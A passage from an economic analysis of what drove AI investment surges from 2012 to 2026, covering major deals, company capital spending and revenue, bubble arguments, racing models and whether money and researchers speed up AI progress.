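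The main difficulty with Perez's account is that its phases are much easier to date afterwards than at the time. The dot-com crash looked like the turning point between installation and deployment, and an investor in 2003 who believed the theory could reasonably have concluded that the worst was over. But a larger financial crisis followed in 2008, and Perez then treated the two crashes as parts of a single turning point.

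## What set off the investment surges since 2012

Investors may fund a technology because customers already pay for it, because someone has shown that it works, or because they expect it to make money later. The table lists some of the main commitments since 2012 and what AI could do or earn at the time.

| Date | Commitment | State of the technology | What the money mainly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
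| December 2012 | Google bids $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton's company | AlexNet has won an image-recognition contest | A demonstration |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for at least $400 million | DeepMind's software can teach itself video games | A demonstration |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | GPT-2 writes passable text, but OpenAI has no product | Expectation |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a reported $10 billion more | ChatGPT has a mass audience and no paid version | A demonstration |
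| 2024 | Four technology companies spend $250 billion on capital projects | Anthropic's annualized revenue reaches $1 billion in December | Expectation |
| 2026 | The same four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic each earn roughly $50 billion a year | Revenue and expectation |

### The deals after AlexNet

*The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how Hinton, who had supervised the AlexNet project, sold his expertise although he had no product. The Chinese search company Baidu had offered $12 million for the rights to the work, and Hinton wondered whether he could get more. On a lawyer's advice, he formed a company with two of his students and auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, sent bids by email. Google won with $44 million, according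 to a blog run by 3M, or nearly $15 million for each of the three people in the company.

Thirteen months later, Google bought DeepMind too. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes a news report that put the price at $400 million and said the deal was led by Google's chief executive, Larry Page, and was largely a purchase of talent. Other reports put the price as high as $650 million. The researcher Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that only about 50 people in the world were experts in deep learning and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them, which works out to more than $30 million per expert even at the lower price.

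Google had a practical use for deep learning before AlexNet's victory in October 2012. According to *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016), Microsoft put the technique into its commercial speech recognition in 2011, and Google did the same in August 2012. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, told Google Cloud that if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centers. Google designed its TPUs because of this calculation. It also reportedly ordered about 40,000 graphics chips from Nvidia in 2014, for around $130 million. Google made these investments after it had a working product, but it was paying for far more use than the product yet had.

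Investors in start-ups moved a little later. Parloff reports 121 funding rounds for AI start-ups in the second quarter of 2016, up from 21 in the same quarter of 2011. Of the $7.5 billion invested over those five years, more than $6 billion came after the start of 2014. Large companies spent even more on acquisitions, with AI deals worth $8.5 billion in 2015 alone, according to The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*.

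Sales of AI hardware were still small in 2016. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $151 million in one quarter that year, and the company credited deep learning with most of the growth. For the year to January 2025, it reported total revenue of $130.5 billion.

Venture investment in AI kept rising for the rest of the decade, from under $3 billion in 2012 to nearly $75 billion in 2020, according to the software consultancy Tag1. That is growth of about 50% a year, though the figures depend heavily on which start-ups count as AI companies. Almost all of this growth came before the public had anything like ChatGPT. Investors had evidence that deep learning was valuable, because it was already useful inside search engines and phones, but little evidence that a start-up could charge for it.

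### Microsoft and OpenAI

An email from June 2019 documents one investor's motives. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about the progress of Google and OpenAI. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) quotes Scott as "very, very worried". He had dismissed DeepMind's work on games and now thought this was a mistake. He changed his mind because Google had built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft took about six months to train such a model because its computers were inadequate, and Scott judged Microsoft to be several years behind.

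Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, saying it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that summer.

The email shows that fear of a rival mattered, but probably makes it look more important than it was. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and lawyers in such a case look for documents about competition. Microsoft also redacted much of it. The company also had a more ordinary commercial reason, since OpenAI agreed to rent its computing power from Microsoft.

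Published scaling laws cannot explain Microsoft's July 2019 investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI's scaling study came out six months later, in January 2020. Microsoft may have seen unpublished results, and GPT-2 had already shown that a larger model could write better text. When Microsoft agreed to a much larger investment of $10 billion in January 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and OpenAI had not begun to charge for it. Developers were paying for OpenAI's other models, but far too little to justify an investment of that size.

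### The steeper rise since late 2024

After ChatGPT, most of the new money went into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), mostly for data centers and chips. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that the combined quarterly capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX has risen sevenfold since the end of 2022 and threefold since the start of 2025, to an annual rate of $1 trillion. It therefore grew roughly 50% a year in 2023 and 2024 and has nearly doubled each year since.

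According to company reports, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the four largest spenders) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They also raised their spending plans during the year.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
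| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and much of the rest went to warehouses and delivery.

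The boom also shows in official statistics. Klein finds that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings reached 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, up from a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. In October 2025, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that AI had raised investment by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. Klein's measure differs from the IMF's, but its rise of 1.2 percentage points suggests that the AI boom has since caught up with the dot-com boom.

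Business investment in software, by contrast, has kept growing at its old pace. This may be because companies outside the technology industry have not yet reorganized around AI. It may also reflect accounting, because a company that rents AI by the month usually records the fee as an operating expense rather than an investment.

Revenue cannot have set off the steeper rise. The rise began around the end of 2024, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion and coding agents were not yet in wide use. Data centers also take a year or more to plan and build, so companies decided on much of their 2025 spending in 2024 or earlier. Revenue could have set off the increases during 2026, which added roughly $90 billion to the four companies' plans in the same months that AI revenue rose faster than ever.

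### What the AI companies earn

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) over time.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Average growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | – |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | 25% |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
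| February 2026 | $14 billion | 25% |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | 36% |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | 58% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 57% |

Start-ups choose how to calculate such figures, but Anthropic's can be checked against the audited accounts it had to publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, with $11.6 billion of it in the second quarter. If the April and May figures in the table are right, Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion in those months. That leaves $5.2 billion for June, which fits the trend, so the annualized figures look realistic.

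OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. News outlets had reported $70 billion in September. The gap comes from sales through partners, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI, on some partner sales, records $80 in revenue. Both are left with $80, and accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to meet OpenAI investors' demand for a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

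The companies also differ in how they report revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. A change in the projection would therefore change the reported figure even if no customer had paid more.

Realized revenue clearly drew money to Anthropic in 2026. Fortune (2026) gives the company's value in December 2025 as $183 billion. Investors had set that price in September, when it was about 37 times annualized revenue of about $5 billion. In May 2026, they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times revenue, and put in another $65 billion. The valuation had risen fivefold since September, more slowly than revenue, which had risen ninefold.

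In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from public investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June.

Even with this much revenue, Anthropic's valuation still depends mostly on expected growth. The data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the $965 billion valuation made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030, with gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. That requires revenue to grow about 65% to 75% a year for four years. This is much slower than Anthropic has been growing, but very few companies have sustained such a pace from a base of $47 billion.

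### Reasons to pay before the revenue arrives

Scaling laws make large investments in AI easier to defend. A company that knows roughly how much better a model will be with ten times the compute can present the cost as a purchase rather than a gamble on an unknown discovery. Tag1 goes too far in calling this "mathematical proof that scaling worked", because scaling laws come from measurement and predict a model's error, not what customers will pay. Investors must still assume that better models will earn enough to cover their costs. Meta, for example, admits that its Muse models are very expensive to run, but expects to make them more than ten times as efficient within a year and says they will be profitable once revenue reaches sufficient scale.

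Governments have played a smaller part than in the booms of the 1960s and 1980s. In *Issue 52* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark describes AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment" and a cause of the national AI plan that the Chinese government issued in 2017. AlphaGo was a demonstration, since a Go program has no military or commercial use. The US government has mostly helped private companies build. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion* mentions a large data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI planned in coordination with Washington. The $40 billion in the title, for Nvidia chips in a single OpenAI data center, came from the private sector.

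Easy capital, a common explanation for bubbles, only partly explains this one. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in mid-2023, and AI investment took off during and after those increases, so cheap borrowing was not the trigger. The technology companies did have plenty of cash from their existing businesses. In the year to September 2025, the four largest spenders had $209 billion left over after paying for their capital projects. General optimism in the stock market does not explain Anthropic's reception either, because American stock indexes were at seven-month lows when its shares rose 17% on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

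Imitation is harder to measure. Parloff wrote in 2016 that venture capitalists who had not heard of deep learning five years earlier had become wary of start-ups without it. Copying others can be sensible, because a competitor's investment is evidence that the competitor knows something. Suppose an investor gives AI a 20% chance of paying off, and thinks that a well-informed company would invest with 80% probability if AI will pay off and 40% if it won't. After seeing one such company invest, the investor should raise the estimate to 33%, and after seeing two, to 50%. But if the second company merely copied the first, its decision adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 33%. Investors who count each imitator as independent evidence can become nearly certain that AI will pay off, even if only one company examined the evidence.

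### Racing for a large prize

If the leading AI company stands to gain $1 trillion, then a 1% better chance of being that company is worth

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

A company that can buy the extra chance for less than $10 billion should do so, even though it will probably lose. It doesn't need AI revenue today, or even a likely prospect of it, to justify the spending. The argument is stronger for a company such as Google, which could lose much of its existing business to a rival's AI and can count those profits as part of the prize.

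If four rival companies all reason this way and each spends $10 billion to raise its chances by one percentage point, their efforts cancel out. Together they have spent $40 billion, and their chances are the same as before.

Economists have a simple model of such contests. A company that spends x while its rivals spend y in total wins a prize V with probability x / (x + y), so its expected profit is

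V · x / (x + y) − x

Each company raises its spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize. For N identical companies, this happens when each spends

x = V · (N − 1) / N²

The table gives the results for a prize of $1 trillion.

| Companies | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
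| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 4 | $188 billion | $750 billion | $63 billion |
| 8 | $109 billion | $875 billion | $16 billion |

With four companies in the race, they spend a total of three-quarters of the prize's value. If all four cut their spending by nine-tenths, each would still have a 25% chance of winning, and together they would save $675 billion. But if only one company made the cut, its chance would fall to about 3% and its expected profit to about $14 billion, so no company has a reason to cut first.

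Spending in this model never exceeds the prize, as long as everyone judges the prize correctly. If the four companies believe the prize is $1 trillion and it is actually $500 billion, they lose $250 billion between them. Overconfidence about winning has the same effect. If each of the four believes it has a 40% chance, they are acting on probabilities that add up to 160%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to research. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit that served their joint interest. Most of the incentive to hurry comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and restraint by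 a single company achieves little. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research, and assumed that total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The model therefore illustrates how strong the effect of rivalry could be, but does not estimate how much investment rivalry has caused.

Competition in AI is also less severe than in a winner-take-all market. OpenAI and Anthropic both have tens of billions in revenue, Google's newest model is gaining customers, and a company in third place can still rent out its data centers. Each company has less reason to race when several can profit. Scott's email is good evidence that Microsoft felt pressure from a rival in 2019, and Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive". But the available evidence does not cleanly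 separate rivalry, imitation and honest expectation of profit, because all three lead companies to raise spending at the same time, and revenue, share prices and the models' abilities have also risen together since 2022.

### The case for a bubble

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, it was negative for all except Microsoft. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of TPU stocks.

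Profits have held up better, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. A company that buys $60 billion of servers with a six-year life pays the cash immediately, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Much of the cost of the current boom has therefore not yet appeared in reported profits.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would justify this spending. About 65% of Google's technical investment goes to servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years. It writes off data centers over seven to 40 years. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 divides in the same way, and data centers last 20 years on average, the assets will lose about $92 billion of value a year. To give investors a 10% return, the companies would have to earn about $165 billion a year from this one year's spending, on top of the cost of electricity and staff.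 OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of roughly $100 billion. The comparison is too harsh because the same data centers also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, but spending in 2027 will probably add another trillion dollars to the total.

Some of the borrowing is hard to see. Meta will own only 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners put up the rest, and Meta will pay them rent starting in 2028 and 2029. Like a loan, this commits Meta to years of payments for something it needs now. Google has committed $152 billion to leases that have not yet begun and similar obligations, and $924 billion to future purchases.

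The AI companies are more exposed, since they have no older business to fall back on. Anthropic has infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Other totals range from $542 billion to $750 billion, depending on whether they include chip leases and options for later years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, often with the right to stop at little or no notice. The commitments Anthropic cannot cancel are about 41 times the roughly $10.8 billion of future purchases that its customers had contracted for in June 2026.

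Suppliers are also financing their customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. If a chip maker lends an AI company $10 billion and the AI company spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales before any ordinary customer has paid. If ordinary customers never buy from the AI company, the chip maker loses the loan and its future sales. Such deals make demand look stronger in good times, but they also mean that several companies lose money when one fails.

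OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn, giving investors a reason to worry. After growing 50% between the second quarter and the third, annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's implied target of around $62 billion. Insiders blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. When the news came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. A difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before also contributed to the falls.

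Official bodies had issued warnings much earlier. The Bank of England said in October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased.

### The reply

Companies that defend the spending say they cannot build fast enough. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Klein describes tight supplies of AI chips and memory. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double that business's revenue in two years. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a "vertical wall of demand", according to Fortune (2026). AI chips today are put to use immediately, unlike much of the cable that telephone companies laid during the dot-com boom.

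A shortage of chips is evidence against simple overbuilding, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI companies are among the largest buyers of computing power and pay for much of it with investors' money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. When it rents from Amazon, the payments count as growth in Amazon's cloud revenue. The shortage could therefore last only as long as investors keep funding research.

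Anthropic's accounts show that at least one company whose only business is AI can cover its present computing costs from sales. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08. It generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. It reported a loss of $80 billion for those six months, but nearly all of that came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. To cover its commitments of several hundred billion dollars as well, Anthropic would need growth that has not happened yet, and it expects its growth rate to decline.

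OpenAI's flat autumn may also reflect its own problems more than weak demand for AI. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was winning customers and that Anthropic had gained substantial ground with businesses. Anthropic's shares were roughly unchanged on the day OpenAI's troubles sent other AI stocks down, and stood 45% above their offer price. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at this year's rate of spending. Two flat months are too few to show whether OpenAI is losing customers to competitors or the market is saturated.

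Investors could lose heavily even if the optimists are right about AI, as railway investors did in Britain in the 1840s. The railway track stayed in use for generations, but much of what AI investors have bought will wear out or become outdated sooner. Roughly two-thirds of Google's technical spending goes on equipment that the company expects to replace within six years. If revenue arrives five years late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but most of the chips will be near the end of their lives.

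## Whether money and talent speed up progress

If money speeds up AI, it does so through a loop. Spending improves the systems, better systems bring in more revenue, and revenue attracts further investment. The strength of the loop depends on three responses:

- a is the percentage by which capability rises when spending rises by 1%.
- b is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%.
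- c is the percentage by which investment rises when revenue rises by 1%.

An extra 1% of spending therefore raises spending in the next round by a · b · c percent. Suppose b is 2, c is 1, and the industry spends 10% more than it had planned. The table shows the extra spending in each round for two values of a.

| Round | a = 0.2 (product 0.4) | a = 0.6 (product 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
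| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 20.7% |

When the product is 0.4, the effect fades, and all the rounds together add up to 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17%. When the product is 1.2, each round is larger than the one before, and spending drives its own growth until one of the responses weakens. Money still buys progress when the product is below 1, but growth then needs a cause outside the loop.

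Only a has a serious estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that time horizons depend on effective compute, and that algorithms improve as developers run more experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's computing power, this gives

g(time horizon) = γ · (1 + r) · g(compute)

Here g is a growth rate, γ is the response of the time horizon to training compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in experiments. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's time horizon and its compute for research and development (R&D) grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so a is about 1.

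Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families. The fit leveled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are too few to be decisive. The estimate of *a* is also much higher than the 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk used for computing power, partly because it doesn't separate out what researchers contribute through better algorithms.

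There are no comparable estimates of b and c, but we can attempt rough ones from Anthropic's accounts. Epoch AI puts the company's revenue at $4.5 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It puts spending on R&D computing at $4.1 billion and $9.7 billion for the same periods. Each value in the table is the logarithm of one growth factor divided by the logarithm of the other.

| Response | Growth compared | Rough value |
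|---|---|---|
| a | OpenAI's time horizon and R&D compute, 2018 to 2025 | 1.0 |
| b | Anthropic's annualized revenue in 2025 (9×) and METR's yearly trend in time horizons since 2023 (6.9×) | 1.1 |
| c | Anthropic's R&D computing bill (4.7×) and revenue (7.2×), 2025 to early 2026, annualized | 0.8 |

The product is about 0.9, but a small error in any of the three values would push it above 1. The method also assumes that revenue caused all the growth in investment and that capability caused all the growth in revenue, although new products and a larger sales force contributed to revenue too. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026 while its models were still improving, so b can be close to zero for a company that is losing customers to rivals.

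Customers may also refuse to keep paying more. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' "sticker shock" in June and quotes Sam Altman calling concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". But Anthropic's sales kept growing that month.

The value of c depends on outside investors as well as on sales. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI's quarterly operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although revenue rose by about 50%. The extra revenue did not cover the extra costs, so further growth still depended on investors' expectations.

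### What the money buys

AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on research. The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of total spending at Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
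| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on R&D computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing that year, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The shares of arithmetic operations may differ from these shares of spending because experiments leave chips idle more often.

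Spending on a final training run produces a better model directly, while spending on experiments helps developers learn what to put into the next one. For example, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but its R&D computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A comparison of the final runs alone would miss this increase and suggest that OpenAI had achieved more with fewer resources.

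Rivals can get much of this knowledge without paying for the experiments, by reading papers, hiring people, or training their models on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. If knowledge spreads this easily, spending on experiments speeds up the field more than it helps the company that paid for them.

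Serving customers brings in revenue, and the same chips can run AI agents that help with research. A company has to divide a limited supply of chips among final training runs, experiments and customers, so if it gains customers quickly, it may have to slow its research until it can rent more chips.

### Whether money caused the speed-up of 2024

Measured progress sped up before capital expenditure began its steep rise around the end of 2024, so the current boom's data centers cannot have caused the speed-up.

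Earlier investment could have contributed, since Microsoft's money paid for much of the research at OpenAI that led to reasoning models. But OpenAI's R&D budget does not seem to have grown unusually fast afterwards. It rose from $5 billion to $9 billion, a factor of 1.8. Chips gave 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so R&D compute grew about 2.7 to 3.6 times, more slowly than the usual fivefold growth in training compute. If progress were proportional to compute, it should have slowed in 2025.

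New methods are more likely to be the direct cause, and they were cheap to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million to train the base model. These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries. DeepSeek also already knew from o1 that the approach worked, whereas the first company to develop such a method has to pay for many ideas that fail.

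Money probably made reasoning models arrive sooner, but how much sooner is unknown. To measure its effect separately, researchers would need a period in which spending changed sharply while training methods stayed the same, and there has been no such period since 2022.

### More researchers and harder problems

The number of people working on machine learning has grown for more than a decade. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from about 1,500 in 2012 to about 21,600 in 2025, an increase of 23% a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew much faster, by a factor of about 2.3 a year since late 2022, according to estimates cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

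The companies could only grow that fast by hiring people who already worked elsewhere. According to Stanford's AI Index, universities and companies each hired just over 40% of new American AI PhDs in 2011. By 2022, companies hired 71% and universities 20%. Moving to companies probably makes each researcher more productive, because companies have far more computing power. But it also leaves fewer people to train the next generation and publish their results, so part of the companies' gain is a loss to the rest of the field.

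Some of the money goes into higher pay rather than more research. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million in 2016. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the increase in American government spending on research went into scientists' salaries, because the supply of scientists responds slowly to spending. A company that doubles everyone's pay to stop them leaving spends more on research but may not produce more of it.

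The supply of ideas also limits progress. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. A constant growth rate can therefore depend on rapidly growing research effort.

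Teresa Fort and colleagues disputed this explanation in 2025. In their data on American companies, patents per researcher had risen, and the link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable. They attributed the slowdown in growth to causes unrelated to patenting. But patent counts are a poor measure of the size of ideas, so they cannot replace a direct measure such as transistors per chip.

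Researchers measure the returns to AI research by how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a best estimate of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published central estimates include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. By these central estimates, efficiency has grown roughly in proportion to research input, though a value of 0.45 would mean severely diminishing returns.

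These estimates probably overstate how much the researchers contributed, because experiments and training runs were growing too. They also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements that help equally at every scale raised efficiency by only about 9% a year. If only these improvements counted, the return would be about 0.1.

At a return of 1.07, progress depends on continued growth in the workforce. When staff grows 2.3-fold each year, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold each year. If staff grew by only 20% a year, the improvement would eventually fall to about 1.2-fold a year. Hiring at the current rate cannot last long, since a company with 5,000 people would have more than 300,000 in five years.

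It is unclear whether more computing power could make up for slower hiring. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computing power can largely replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. The data cover too few companies and years to show which version is right.

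### Davidson's model of a spending surge

The best-known model of how usefulness could trigger investment is in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. That time depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires and how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, with a possible range of 10 to 100 million times.

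The speed of progress depends on investment. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and spending then grows faster. Effective compute for the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then slows to 2.5-fold once that run uses as large a share of the world's AI chips as it practically can. At an average of half an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

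AI also speeds up AI research and economic growth, and that growth funds larger training runs. Davidson's best-guess scenario, which includes these effects and other complications, takes about five years. The median across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions is about three years.

Davidson's assumptions about the period after the wake-up look low compared with what has already happened.

| Quantity | Assumption after the wake-up | Actual growth |
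|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | Doubled about every 8 months, 2023 to 2025 |
| Input to software research | 25% a year | Staff at leading companies up about 130% a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | Doubled about every 8 months, 2012 to 2023 |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 5× a year, later 2.5× | 10× to 260× a year |

The trigger was also too late, and the median simulation put the wake-up in 2036. Davidson equates automating 1% of cognitive tasks with adding about $0.5 trillion a year to the world economy, so 6% corresponds to about $3 trillion, or about 30 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue understates the benefit, and the 6% refers to what AI could do if companies adopted it, so AI may have reached this level by 2026. But it had clearly not done so in early 2023, when spending on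 chips began to climb.

Davidson expected that impressive demonstrations could attract investors before revenue did, and called the model's treatment of investment "hacky". The general idea that visible potential would bring in much more money was right, but investors responded in several steps, starting with AlexNet, rather than all at once.

If the distance is a factor of 10,000, effective compute growing at its recent rate would cover it in roughly two to four years, even without help from AI. The factor is a guess based on evidence such as the differences between GPT models and the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees, so this is a reason to take a fast transition seriously rather than a forecast.

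### AI's contribution to its own development

A better model can also speed up research without earning any money first, if developers use it to build the next one. This second loop could matter even if revenue stopped growing. In a research note, METR (2026) says the least certain part of this loop is how much faster algorithms improve when models become more capable. METR lists possible bottlenecks in data, experiments and computing power but finds none strong enough to rule out a long acceleration.

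Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's work but cannot yet design its own successor. OpenAI has published similar evidence, and Willison (2026) writes that its researchers began using coding agents seriously this year. Anthropic's investors are also betting on AI speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails.

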